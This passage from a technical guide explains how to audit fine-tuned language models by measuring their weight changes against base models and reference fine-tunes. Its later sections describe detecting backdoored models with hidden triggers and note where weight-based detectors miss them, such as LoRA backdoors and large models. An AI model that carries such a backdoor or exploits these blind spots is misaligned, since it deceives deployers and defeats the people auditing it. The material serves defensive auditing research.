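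Wang also tested whether the specialists' layers still work together with the base model's, by gradually moving all the layers from the derivative's weights to the base's and measuring the loss on Wikipedia text. For four ordinary instruct models, the loss fell slightly along the way. For Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, it rose by 6.7 to 7.8 nats. A rise of 7 nats means the typical probability of the correct next token is about 1,100 times lower. The embeddings and output head appear to have stayed at the derivative's values, so some of the rise may come from combining the derivative's embeddings with the base's layers.

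Neither a failed interpolation nor a large delta proves continued pretraining. The instruct version of Llama 3.2 1B also failed the interpolation test, with a rise of about 2.7 nats, and Wang's average relative norm for the instruct version of Gemma 1 2B is 61%.

### How distance grows with training

Pretraining checkpoints show how a delta grows over long runs. Shiromani subtracted earlier checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B from the final checkpoint of its main pretraining stage.

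| Steps before the end of the stage | Relative norm |
|---|---|
| 814 | 2.7% |
| 7,814 | 6.5% |
| 30,814 | 10.2% |
| 100,814 | 15.6% |
| 400,814 | 35.6% |
| 1,000,814 | 91.8% |

For windows shorter than 10,000 steps, the distance grows roughly as the number of steps to the power 0.35–0.42. Doubling the window therefore multiplies the distance by about 1.3, compared with 1.4 for random steps and 2 for aligned ones. Beyond 400,000 steps, the distance grows almost in proportion to the window, because longer windows include earlier steps, when the learning rate was much higher. Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B has moved about as far from its base as Olmo 3 moved in the last million steps of this stage.

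A falling learning rate can bend these curves in either direction. Shiromani's Pythia-1.4B checkpoints can be measured forward from step 100,000 or backward from step 143,000, and the learning rate fell between those steps.

| Length of the window | Forward from step 100,000 | Backward from step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | 2.7% | 1.2% |
| 4,000 steps | 4.5% | 2.3% |
| 16,000 steps | 7.3% | 4.7% |

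The forward distances grow with training length to a power of about 0.36, and the backward distances grow with a power of about 0.49. Extending a forward window adds progressively smaller steps, while extending a backward window adds larger ones, so the power at a constant learning rate is probably in between. With a power of 0.4, an auditor estimating the delta for a run ten times as long would multiply a known delta by about 2.5, though a different learning rate could easily change it by more than that.

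### When the new text resembles the old

The mixture of text may also affect how far the weights move. Elhady and colleagues compared training on Basque alone with training on a mixture that was 20% English. Without English, the weights moved 7 times as far after 100 steps and 15 times as far after 1,000. Both models predicted Basque text about equally well, with perplexities of 3.58 and 3.35. But on a test of finding a pattern from a few examples, the model trained on Basque alone fell from 44.7% to 20.1%, while the model trained on the mixture scored 43.4%.

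Leaving out English plausibly increases the distance, because an abrupt change of text makes gradients point in more similar directions from step to step. The reported distances are harder to accept. Elhady and colleagues also state that the Basque-only model moved further in its first 10 steps than the mixed model did in its whole run. But the learning rate was still warming up, and the first 10 rates add up to only 0.0000055. If the optimizer was AdamW, even perfectly aligned steps would move a weight by about that much, roughly a thousandth of how far 10,000 random steps would move one in the mixed model.

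Elhady and colleagues limited the drift by averaging the weights after each step, keeping 92% of the old value and 8% of the new one. This is the same as taking a step 8% as large, which lowers the peak learning rate to 8 × 10⁻⁶. It is also puzzling, then, that the averaged model reached a perplexity of 2.98 while a preliminary run at nearly the same rate, 10⁻⁵, reached 8.29. The preliminary run may have differed in other ways. Until someone repeats these measurements, an auditor should not use the factors of 7 and 15 as a baseline.

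### Where continued pretraining changes a model

Gu, Fu and colleagues argue in *Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates* (2025) that continued pretraining mainly changes the feed-forward blocks. They trained LoRA adapters on two versions each of Qwen (Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B) and InternLM, then compared the activations. Activation patterns were similar across versions in attention but differed noticeably in the feed-forward blocks. However, similar activations do not show that the attention weights stayed the same.

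Shiromani's weight measurements suggest that the change is spread more evenly. In the short pretraining windows, 64% of the squared change was in the feed-forward matrices, 26% in attention and 10% in the embeddings and output head. Each part's share of the change was close to its share of Olmo 3's weights, so a typical attention weight moved about as far as a typical feed-forward weight. In the million-step window, the embeddings' share rose to 43%, far above their share of the weights. The Tibetan model also changed most in its embeddings and output head.

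*Adapting Large Language Models to Low-Resource Tibetan* also reports a correlation of almost 1.0 across layers between the changes from continued pretraining and those from SFT, and concludes that SFT worked largely within the directions that pretraining had set. If the SFT changes were measured from the original base model, they include the changes from continued pretraining, so a high correlation is almost automatic. The average change was 2.29 after continued pretraining and 2.33 after SFT, so SFT added little to the size. The correlation also compares only the sizes of the changes in each layer, so it can't show whether they share a direction.

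Continued pretraining can change only some of a model's layers. *Enemray* (2026), a project to teach a model Hassaniya Arabic, put rank-16 LoRA adapters in the first ten and last two of 42 layers and left the gate projections frozen. This changed 72 of the model's 294 projection matrices. SFT then put adapters on all 294. If the SFT adapters had rank s, merging both sets would give a delta of rank at most 16 + s in those 72 matrices and at most s in the other 222. This recipe would therefore normally produce a delta with a uniform low rank, plus extra directions in the outer layers.

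Some developers add new layers and train only those. If a new layer copies an existing one but has its output and down projections set to zero, it adds nothing to the residual stream, so the model's output is unchanged at first. For these two projections, subtracting the copied layer's weights W from the trained weights gives −W plus whatever training added, so the delta's relative norm is near 100% even after very little training. Zero is a better baseline for them than W because their training started from zero.

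### Why unseen tokens change in some tables and not in others

The embedding table and the output head each have one row per token, but training updates their rows differently. An input embedding row affects the model only where its token appears in the text, so its gradient is the sum of the upstream gradients at those positions. If the token never appears, the gradient is zero and AdamW changes the row only through weight decay.

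The embedding rows of tokens that don't appear in the training data all shrink by the same factor, about exp(−λ × the sum of the learning rates), where λ is the weight decay. At a constant learning rate of 10⁻⁴ with λ = 0.1, that factor is 0.905 after 10,000 steps. Each row's delta would have a norm 9.5% as large as the old row's, but the new row would have a cosine of almost exactly 1 with the old one, so an auditor could calculate the total weight decay from the shrinkage. If the developer exempted the embeddings from weight decay, these rows would not change.

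In the output head, every row takes part in every prediction. Let h be the final residual vector and p the probability that the model gives to a token. The gradient for that token's row is (p − 1)h if the token is the correct answer and ph if it is not. Suppose h = (1, 2) and the model chooses among three tokens, of which the first is correct:

| Token | Probability | Gradient of its output row |
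|---|---|---|
| correct next token | 0.7 | (−0.3, −0.6) |
| another token in the text | 0.2 | (0.2, 0.4) |
| token that never appears | 0.1 | (0.1, 0.2) |

Training moves each row against its gradient, so the unseen token's row moves away from the hidden state h and its score falls. This happens at every position because softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero. AdamW divides by the recent size of the gradient, so a row can move substantially even when the token's probability p is small. But a gradient far below the constant ε, often 10⁻⁸, hardly moves the row.

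Training pushes the output rows of all unseen tokens away from the same final hidden vectors, so the deltas of these rows should point in similar directions. A single strong direction in an output-head delta can therefore be a normal result of training.

When the input and output embeddings are tied, the shared table gets both kinds of gradient, so even an unseen token's row changes. Shiromani's runs are consistent with this. Qwen2.5-7B has a separate input embedding table that holds about 7% of the model's weights. About 4% of the model's weights stayed unchanged, which is equivalent to about three fifths of that table's rows. Qwen2.5-0.5B ties the two tables, and essentially none of its weights stayed the same.

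In an untied model without weight decay on the embeddings, the input rows that didn't change belong to tokens that were absent from the training text. If a publisher claims to have trained on Basque alone but the rows for thousands of Chinese tokens changed, its description of the training data is incomplete. A few changed Chinese rows are weaker evidence, because web text often contains stray words in other languages.

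Embeddings can change substantially in post-training too. Altaf found that post-training changed the embeddings of Qwen3-0.6B by 13%, about as much as the projections.

### Added tokens, padding and replaced tokenizers

A tokenizer trained mostly on English splits words in other languages into many short pieces. Developers can add longer tokens for the new language so that the same text takes fewer tokens. Elhady and colleagues kept Llama 2's vocabulary, partly because it already supported the scripts they needed. Adding 8,000 tokens would enlarge the input embedding and output tables from 32,000 to 40,000 rows each, and the base model would have no matching rows to subtract from the new ones.

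A developer can fill new rows with small random numbers, the average of all the old rows, or the average of the rows for the pieces that the new token replaces. In the output head, averaging all the old rows limits the new token's starting probability, while a random row does not. With V old tokens, the new token's score is the average of the V old scores. The exponential of an average is never larger than the average of the exponentials, so softmax gives one new token a probability of at most 1/(V + 1).

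The method used to initialize new embedding rows can still be visible after training. For example, if the rows all started as the same average, those whose tokens never appear in the training data stay identical in an untied input embedding. If an auditor can identify the starting value, subtracting it from a new row gives the change due to training. Otherwise, the profile can report only the row's norm.

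A fine-tuned model may use new tokens even when its embedding tables have the same shape as the base model's. Many developers pad these tables to a convenient multiple because the hardware runs faster that way. A tokenizer with 32,003 tokens, for example, might come with tables of 32,064 rows, the next multiple of 64, which leaves 61 rows without a token. A developer who adds two markers for the start and end of a chat turn can assign them to two of these spare rows. Those two rows may show very large relative changes, because they were untrained before and the markers appeared in every training example.

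Replacing the tokenizer causes a bigger problem because the same row, say row 500, may belong to different tokens in the base model and the derivative. Subtracting by row number then gives cosines near 0 and relative norms near or above 100% in both vocabulary tables, even if the projections have hardly changed. When the projections match normally but the vocabulary tables don't, this suggests that the vocabulary was reordered or replaced.

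### Matching rows by token

To subtract the rows correctly, an auditor needs both models' tokenizer files as well as their weights. The procedure has five steps:

1. List each model's tokens and row numbers, including tokens stored in a separate file of additions.
2. Convert every token to the bytes it stands for, keeping any leading space, because tokenizers use different symbols for spaces. Match special markers by their role.
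3. Subtract the base row from the derivative row for every token that appears in both lists.
4. List new tokens, removed tokens and padding rows separately.
5. Repeat the subtraction for the output head, unless both models tie it to the embeddings.

In the following example, each embedding has two numbers. The derivative's tokenizer puts a new turn marker first, which moves the three old tokens down by one row.

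| Token | Row in base → derivative | Base vector | Derivative vector | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| turn marker | none → 0 | none | (0.05, 0.02) | new row |
| "the" | 0 → 1 | (0.40, 0.10) | (0.42, 0.10) | (0.02, 0.00) |
| "cat" | 1 → 2 | (−0.20, 0.30) | (−0.20, 0.33) | (0.00, 0.03) |
| "run" | 2 → 3 | (0.10, −0.50) | (0.10, −0.50) | (0.00, 0.00) |

Subtracting rows 0, 1 and 2 by row number compares the turn marker with "the", "the" with "cat", and "cat" with "run". The squared differences sum to 1.332 and the squared base entries to 0.56, so the relative norm is √(1.332/0.56), or 154%. Matching rows by token instead gives a relative norm of √(0.0013/0.56), or 4.8%. The row for "run" is unchanged. If this is an untied input embedding, that suggests the word never appeared in the training text.

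Cosines can still be near zero after matching if the developer reinitialized the embedding table with random values. In that case the large change is real, and the lineage check has to rely on the projections. The new vocabulary can also indirectly affect tokens it shares with the old one. When a longer token replaces a string of short pieces, those pieces appear less often in the tokenized text, so their input rows get fewer updates than they would have with the old tokenizer.

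## Comparing the deltas of different fine-tunes as task vectors

To compare the directions of two deltas, researchers treat each whole weight delta as one long vector, which they call a task vector. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced the idea as a way to edit models. If τ is the task vector, the edited model is

θ_new = θ_base + λτ

where λ is a scale that the developer tunes on held-out data. Setting λ to 1 gives the fine-tuned model, and a negative λ moves the weights the opposite way.

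Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the task vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Subtracting a random vector of the same size in each layer changed neither figure. They also combined image classifiers by adding their task vectors. With two tasks, the combined model kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of the separately fine-tuned models. With all eight tasks, it kept 91.2%, compared with 99.4% for a model trained on all eight together.

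Ilharco and colleagues found that the task vectors were nearly orthogonal, except between similar tasks such as reading handwritten digits and reading house numbers. They suggested that this was why adding the vectors caused so little interference.

Later work complicates that explanation. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) replaced each image model with its linear approximation around the base weights. Addition then gave much lower accuracy, so nonlinear effects must contribute to the success of addition. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) found clear correlations between ordinary image task vectors and reduced those correlations with a penalty during training. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still treats near-orthogonality as a condition for successful addition. But near-orthogonality isn't sufficient,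 since the two reinforcement learning models in *Sparsity Curse* had nearly orthogonal deltas and merged badly.

### Cosine and subspace overlap

The cosine between two deltas is computed in the same way as the cosine between two checkpoints' weights. For two random deltas with N entries, it is typically about ±1/√N, or ±0.00024 for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. Cosines between random low-rank deltas have the same spread.

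Deltas from unrelated fine-tunes are more similar than chance would predict. *Mostly Reading* (2026) compared 150 rank-8 LoRA adapters trained on different documents. The mean cosine over all 11,175 pairs was 0.0066, and the lowest was about 0.004, while random adapters would give values within about 0.00002 of zero. Adapters trained on documents about similar subjects were only slightly more similar. A cosine of 0.007 is therefore ordinary for two unrelated fine-tunes, even though it is far above chance.

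Principal angles compare only the strongest directions. Take the top k left singular vectors of each delta as the columns of two matrices, U_A and U_B. The singular values of U_AᵀU_B are the cosines of the k principal angles, and the average of their squares is the subspace overlap:

overlap = ‖U_AᵀU_B‖² / k

Suppose k is 2 and the two planes share one direction but are 60° apart in the other. The cosines are 1 and 0.5, so the overlap is (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625. Two random k-dimensional subspaces of an m-dimensional space have an expected overlap of k/m, which is about 0.0005 for k = 2 and m = 4,096. The smallest angle between two random 10-dimensional subspaces of that space is typically about 85°.

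### Different losses on the same data

Nikolich and colleagues trained their Qwen3-4B attention adapters with several losses, all from the same random initialization. Every method except online GRPO used the same collection of answers from a larger model. The table compares each delta with that of SFT on all the answers, right or wrong. Each angle is the median, over 144 matrices, of the smallest of ten principal angles.

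| Method | How it differs from SFT | Cosine with SFT | Smallest angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFT | uses only correct answers | 0.98 | 7° |
| RIFT | weights answers by reward | 0.97 | 8° |
| Offline GRPO | scores answers against others to the same prompt | 0.74 | 19° |
| DFT | weights each token by the model's own probability for it | 0.57 | 27° |
| DPO | compares preferred and rejected answers | 0.06 | 55° |
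| Online GRPO | generates new answers during training | 0.025 | – |

Removing or down-weighting wrong answers hardly changed the direction. Nikolich and colleagues attribute most of the gap between the two GRPO versions to the new answers. That is plausible, but the online run also had fewer steps, and the paper lists its learning rate as both 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵. DPO used a learning rate ten times lower than SFT and far less data. In a separate test, changing only SFT's learning rate tenfold gave a cosine of about 0.55, so part of DPO's distance from SFT may come from its settings.

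### Why two LoRA seeds look unrelated

The high cosines in the table depend partly on the shared initialization. When Nikolich and colleagues trained with the same loss from two random seeds, the cosine was only 0.07 at the lowest learning rate and 0.36 at the highest. But a model halfway between the two had almost the same loss as either, which suggests that both runs reached much the same solution.

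The low cosines come from LoRA's random matrix A, which limits the first step to a few random input directions. If two seeds have the same full fine-tuning gradient but different A, the expected cosine between their first steps under plain gradient descent is about r/(n + r) for rank r and n input dimensions. With r = 32 and n = 4,096, that is 0.008. Higher learning rates move A further from its random start, which is probably why they raise the cosine.

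The random seed affects the input side of the delta. Across seeds, the strongest input directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.07, compared with 0.99 for the strongest output directions. Sharing a seed makes the input directions more similar. DPO's strongest input direction had a cosine similarity of 0.66–0.70 with those of the other methods, although the deltas as a whole were nearly orthogonal.

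Two other studies found the same mismatch between weights and function. In *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026), adapters from different seeds had a cosine similarity of only 0.026, but the changes they made to the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.93. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) measured cosine similarities of 0.14–0.24 between the low-rank updates of image models from different seeds, and 0.93–0.97 between the changes in how those models matched images to text. An auditor should therefore compare LoRA deltas by their output directions, or compare activations instead.

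### Overlaps after full fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning has no random matrix A, so different seeds start from identical weights. Altaf measured the overlap of the top 16 output directions in the matched runs on instructions, Wikipedia and code. Repeat runs used a new seed and a new sample from the same dataset.

| Pair of deltas | Qwen2.5-0.5B | SmolLM2-360M |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, repeated | 0.32 | 0.51 |
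| Wikipedia, repeated | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Code, repeated | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Instructions and Wikipedia | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Instructions and code | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Wikipedia and code | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Wikipedia and shuffled Wikipedia | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Chance | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The kind of data affects direction far more clearly than stable rank. But the gap is wide on SmolLM2 and narrow on Qwen, so a threshold set on one model would not work on the other. The chance level also varies by matrix. On Qwen, it is 0.003 for the gate and up projections, which have 4,864 rows, and 0.125 for the key and value projections, which have 128.

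### Deltas that share an earlier stage

Deltas can also look similar because their models went through the same earlier training. *ACLArena* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning on four domains in turn. Measured from the original base, the deltas after the e-commerce and instruction-following stages had a cosine of 0.98, but the second delta includes all of the first. When *ACLArena* measured each stage from the previous checkpoint, no cosine exceeded 0.004 in absolute value.

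If the later stage's delta is orthogonal to the combined delta of all earlier stages and s times as large, the cosine between the total deltas before and after that stage is 1/√(1 + s²). A cosine of 0.98 then means that instruction-following training moved the weights about a fifth as far as all the earlier stages together. An auditor who finds a cosine this high should look for a shared parent before concluding that two models learned the same task.

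### Dropping most of a delta

Many entries of a delta can be changed or removed with little effect on the model. *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) showed this with DARE (drop and rescale). DARE keeps each entry with probability p, sets the rest to zero, and divides the kept entries by p, so the average change in each output stays the same.

Suppose an output of the delta is the sum of 4,096 contributions, each of size c. If they all have the same sign, the sum is 4,096c, and keeping a random tenth of them, scaled up tenfold, causes an error of about 192c, or 5%. If their signs are random, the sum is typically only 64c, so the same error is three times the size of the sum. DARE therefore works when many small changes add up in the same direction.

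In the models they tested, Yu and colleagues could usually remove 90% of a delta's entries without losing the effect of SFT. They could remove 99% from the delta of WizardMath-70B, but not from those of the 7B and 13B versions. The experiment supports the conclusion that the effect of SFT is spread over many entries. Yu and colleagues draw a broader conclusion, that SFT mainly unlocks abilities the base model already has.

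DARE fails on large deltas. WizardCoder-Python-13B was fine-tuned from Code Llama, which had been trained from Llama 2 on 500 billion more tokens. When Yu and colleagues computed the delta by subtracting Llama 2 instead of Code Llama, dropping 10% of its entries lowered the model's coding score from 63.4% to zero.

Very low keep rates also hurt performance, because the rescaling magnifies the random errors. At p = 0.01, standard DARE multiplies the surviving entries by 100. *DARE the Extreme* (Deng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that a smaller factor works better. On a grammar test, a fine-tuned BERT model scored 56.2 with its full delta, 4.3 after standard DARE and 49.0 with a tuned factor.

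*BitDelta* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) keeps every entry of the delta but stores only its sign, plus one scale per matrix. The scale starts as the average absolute change, and a short training run then adjusts it to match the fine-tuned model's outputs. On GSM8K, Llama 2 7B scored 13.6%, its chat version 22.7%, and the chat version compressed with BitDelta 20.2%. A rank-128 approximation of the delta reached 17.8% at best. *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) lists BitDelta among the edits that reduce performance, though the loss here is small.

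DARE and BitDelta both leave recognizable deltas. When DARE keeps a fraction p = 0.1 of the entries, about 90% of the delta is exactly zero. The norm is multiplied by 1/√p, or about 3.2, and the cosine with the original delta is √p, or about 0.32. BitDelta gives all the entries in a matrix the same absolute value before rounding. If the original entries follow a bell curve, the cosine with the original delta is √(2/π), or about 0.80. An unusual profile can therefore result from a publisher's routine use of either method to compress or merge models.

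### Predicting the damage from DARE

Shiromani derives how much DARE should change a model's predictions. If Δᵢ is one entry of the delta, DARE changes it by

eᵢ = Δᵢ(1/p − 1) with probability p, and −Δᵢ otherwise

The average of eᵢ is zero, and the average of eᵢ² is Δᵢ²(1 − p)/p. With p = 0.1, for example, the error is 9Δᵢ a tenth of the time and −Δᵢ otherwise, so its average square is 8.1Δᵢ² + 0.9Δᵢ² = 9Δᵢ².

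For small weight changes, the change in the model's predictions is

KL ≈ ½ · sum over i and j of Fᵢⱼ Δᵢ Δⱼ

Here Fᵢⱼ measures how changes to weights i and j jointly affect the predictions, and Fᵢᵢ is the sensitivity to weight i alone. DARE's errors are independent, so on average the terms with different i and j cancel. The expected damage is

½ · (1 − p)/p · sum of Fᵢᵢ Δᵢ²

Giving every entry of the delta a random sign would also cancel those terms, and would change the predictions by ½ · sum of Fᵢᵢ Δᵢ² on average. Shiromani defines ρ_sign as the KL of the real delta divided by the average KL of these sign-flipped versions. It is the part of a delta's leverage that comes from how its signs fit together. Dividing the expected damage by the delta's own KL gives

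relative damage ≈ (1 − p) / (p · ρ_sign)

The table compares this prediction with measurements on two released deltas.

| Delta | ρ_sign | Share kept | Predicted damage | Measured damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B, RLVR | 474 | 50% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| | | 10% | 1.9% | 2.0% |
| | | 1% | 21% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 18.4 | 50% | 5.4% | 4.8% |
| | | 10% | 49% | 53% |

Across six deltas, the formula was accurate to within about a factor of two whenever it predicted damage below 50%. It assumes that the base model and the derivative are equally sensitive to each weight. This assumption is less accurate for the OLMo 2 DPO delta, where the damage was 1.75 times the prediction at every keep rate. Once the predicted damage passes about 100%, the small-change approximation no longer holds and DARE has already failed. Deltas with ρ_sign below about 6, including the large SFT deltas of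 Olmo 3, reach that point by the time DARE drops 90% of the entries.

Solving the formula for p gives the share of entries to keep for a tolerated relative damage ε:

p = 1 / (1 + ε · ρ_sign)

For 10% damage, that is about 2% of the OLMo 2 RLVR delta but 76% of an SFT delta with a ρ_sign of 3.2. The formula predicts changes in output probabilities, and a benchmark score may fall by a larger or smaller amount.

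### Comparing a suspect delta with known ones

An auditor can use a delta's direction to test a claim about training data that can't be tested from its size or spectrum. On SmolLM2, Altaf found overlaps above 0.3 only between runs on the same kind of data. If a publisher describes a SmolLM2 derivative as instruction-tuned, an auditor can compare its delta with that of a known instruction fine-tune of the same base. But Altaf's repeated runs used the same dataset, so the deltas from two different instruction datasets could overlap less.

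Chance can't produce a cosine of 0.9 between two large deltas, so they must share something, such as data, a LoRA initialization or an earlier training stage. A low cosine is weak grounds for doubting a publisher's account, because it can come from a different LoRA seed, a different learning rate or answers generated during training. A similar direction also doesn't prove that two models learned the same thing, since Altaf's DPO run overlapped about as much with the swapped-label run (0.27) as with its own repeat (0.28).

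Comparing directions is also a poor way to find a small addition to an ordinary delta. If someone adds an unrelated change a tenth as large as the delta, the cosine between the versions with and without it is 0.995. An auditor rarely has the version without it, and ordinary training runs differ from each other by far more than this. To find the addition, the auditor would need to know its likely direction, or it would have to be concentrated in a few matrices.

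## Using ordinary profiles to spot anomalous changes

An auditor can only call a delta unusual by comparing it with deltas from similar training. The comparison has five steps:

1. Confirm the lineage with the cosine between the two checkpoints' weights.
2. Infer the type of training from the delta's size, rank and exact zeros, and check it against the publisher's description.
3. Build a reference population of fine-tunes that share the base model, the training method and roughly the same recipe.
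4. Score each cell of the suspect's profile against the same cell in the references.
5. Investigate the outliers, starting with ordinary explanations.

Step 2 can reveal a discrepancy immediately. A relative norm of 5% doesn't fit a claim of DPO alone at normal learning rates, and a rank of 16 in every matrix doesn't fit a claim of full fine-tuning. A careless model card could explain either discrepancy, so it makes sense to build references for both the training the delta suggests and the training the publisher claims.

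Most published tests of detection methods use backdoored models, which have a hidden behaviour switched on by a secret trigger, such as a phrase.

### Building a reference population

The references need to have the same base model as the suspect model because the same training changes different models differently. In *TopoTuner*'s experiments, for example, the attention matrices that changed most were the value and output projections in Llama but the query and key projections in Qwen.

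Differences in training recipe can also cause false alarms. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for backdoors by comparing a suspect model with clean fine-tunes of the same base. Two of six clean models scored 5–6% above the detection threshold, only because Khilar had trained them at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling every delta to the typical size of the clean ones removed both false alarms, and the method still flagged every backdoored model in the test.

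The training data may not need to match as closely. In one of Khilar's earlier tests, the clean reference models were trained on an unrelated task, and the method still found the trigger in all six backdoored models.

An auditor needs more reference fine-tunes to score 224 cells separately than to give a model a single score. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives each model a single score based on reference fine-tunes of several kinds. Four references of each kind gave nearly the same scores as sixteen for Llama and Mistral models, and eight were enough for Qwen and OLMo.

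Auditors can collect public derivatives as references or train their own. Public ones show how much real fine-tunes vary, but their documentation may be wrong and some may have been tampered with. Using medians limits the influence of a few bad references. An auditor's own fine-tunes have a known history, but they tend to resemble one another more than models from different developers do. The normal range is then too narrow, so ordinary derivatives look anomalous.

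### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A publisher says a 32-layer derivative is a full fine-tune on instructions. An auditor trains 12 clean fine-tunes with the stated recipe, varying the seed and the instruction dataset, and measures the relative norm in all 224 cells.

The median cell is 2.0% in the suspect and 1.6% in the references. A slightly higher learning rate would explain that difference, so the auditor divides each cell by its own model's median and compares the resulting ratios:

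score = ln(suspect's ratio / typical reference ratio) / spread

The typical ratio is the geometric mean of the references' ratios, and the spread is the standard deviation of their logarithms. Logarithms make doubling and halving count equally.

| Cell | Relative norm | Suspect's ratio | Typical ratio | Spread | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| layer 5, query | 2.2% | 1.10 | 1.05 | 0.08 | 0.6 |
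| layer 14, down | 3.4% | 1.70 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 6.4 |
| layer 31, value | 3.4% | 1.70 | 1.60 | 0.12 | 0.5 |

The last two cells have the same relative norm, but only the one in layer 14 is unusual, because the value projection in layer 31 changes a lot in every fine-tune of this base model.

Twelve references give only rough estimates of the typical ratio and the spread. If the logarithms are normally distributed, the auditor can allow for this by dividing the score by √(1 + 1/12) and using a t distribution with 11 degrees of freedom. A score at least as extreme as 6.4 would then occur by chance in any given cell about 8 times in 100,000, and in at least one of the 224 cells in at most 1.7% of clean models.

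The auditor next examines the down projection in layer 14. One direction holds 70% of the delta's energy there, compared with 4–6% in the references. Removing that direction lowers the cell's ratio from 1.70 to 0.93, close to the typical 0.90. The change looks like an ordinary fine-tune plus one added direction. Someone may have planted a behaviour, or they may have corrected a single fact, which some model-editing methods do by changing one down projection along one direction. The auditor then needs to find out what the direction does.

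### False alarms from many cells and few references

Suppose the auditor sets a threshold that a clean cell crosses once in 1,000 times. If the 224 cells are independent, the chance that at least one of them crosses it is

1 − 0.999²²⁴ ≈ 0.20

About a fifth of clean models would therefore get a flag. Scoring four independent measures in each cell would raise this to 59%.

The simplest correction is to divide the tolerated overall false-alarm rate by the number of cells. For an overall rate of 5%, a clean model would then cross any given cell's threshold about once in 4,500 times. This works even if the cells are correlated, although it is then stricter than necessary.

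Another approach uses only each model's highest score. The auditor scores each reference against the others and records its highest cell score. With 12 references, an ordinary suspect has roughly a 1 in 13 chance of beating all of their highest scores. Reducing that chance to 1 in 100 takes 99 references.

Small populations also cause false alarms when the auditor treats the estimated average and spread as exact. On a bell curve, one score in 1,000 falls beyond ±3.29. The table shows what happens if the auditor uses that cutoff without the correction for a small number of references.

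| Clean references | Chance of a false flag in one cell | Expected false flags in 224 cells |
|---|---|---|
| unlimited | 0.1% | 0.2 |
| 20 | 0.5% | 1.0 |
| 12 | 0.9% | 2.0 |
| 5 | 4.0% | 8.9 |

Real scores may not follow a bell curve. Khilar scores tokens in standard deviations from the clean average, and the highest scores of clean models ranged from 0.9 in one part of the network to 14.7 in another. Two clean models could also differ by a factor of two or three in the same part of the network. Thresholds should therefore come from clean models the auditor has left out of the reference population, not from a textbook formula.

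### Ordinary explanations for unusual findings

| Finding | Ordinary explanations | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| One dominant layer | single-layer training, adapters on one layer, or a layer copied from another derivative | compare that layer with other derivatives of the same base |
| Very low rank | a merged LoRA adapter, a compressed full fine-tune, or a delta so small that rounding hides most of it | count the directions above the rounding floor and see whether the matrices agree |
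| Untouched modules | frozen weights, adapters on chosen modules, or steps too small for bf16 | see whether every entry is identical or only the larger ones |
| A few changed embedding rows | chat markers in spare rows, or training of added tokens only | look up the tokens and compare answers with and without them |
| One added direction in a single matrix | a corrected fact | decode the direction into words |

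Embedding rows are worth checking because fine-tuning can change a trigger word's row by an unusually large amount. Khilar describes an earlier method, Fine-mixing, which divides the change in each row of BERT's embedding table by the logarithm of the word's frequency. Trigger words scored about 0.44 and ordinary words below 0.1.

An unremarkable embedding table is weak evidence that a model is clean. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) ranked 72,558 tokens by how far their embedding rows had moved in five fully fine-tuned models with backdoors. The highest-ranked trigger token placed between 40th and 8,106th, depending on the model. Standard LoRA doesn't change the embeddings, so a backdoor trained with it wouldn't show up there.

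### Size and spectrum as warning signs

Backdoor training can make a delta larger than clean training would. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of hidden backdoors in models that use tools, compared poisoned fine-tunes with benign ones trained the same way but without the poisoned half of the data. For each tensor, it used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, to measure how far the weight distribution had shifted. The highest value in the poisoned model was 2.20 times the benign value for Qwen3-4B and 1.46 times for Qwen3-8B. The difference remained when the models had trained for the same number of steps.

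These values would not work as a general threshold, because the benign 8B model scored 0.0280, about four times as high as the poisoned 4B model at 0.0067. The comparison also includes only one benign value for each model size, so it doesn't show how much benign fine-tunes differ from one another.

Studies of LoRA adapters report better results. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) calibrated a detector on 400 benign adapters for each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion weights. The detector calculates five spectral statistics for each of the four attention projections, or 20 numbers per adapter. It separated poisoned from benign adapters perfectly, and the poisoned ones had more concentrated singular values. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) also reports perfect separation using simple norms within one group of adapters trained with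 several seeds.

Perfect separation within a matched group may not hold outside it. In Altaf's experiments, fine-tuning on text with shuffled words produced the most concentrated deltas, so a detector that flags concentrated deltas might also flag a harmless fine-tune on poor data.

Tampering is also harder to detect in larger models. Khilar cites a weights-only detector whose AUROC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen tampered model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. TrojAI, a multi-year US government research programme on backdoors, also found that weight analysis works best on small models with reference sets and becomes much less effective on large, complex ones, according to its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall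 and colleagues, 2026).

### Comparing directions with TRACE

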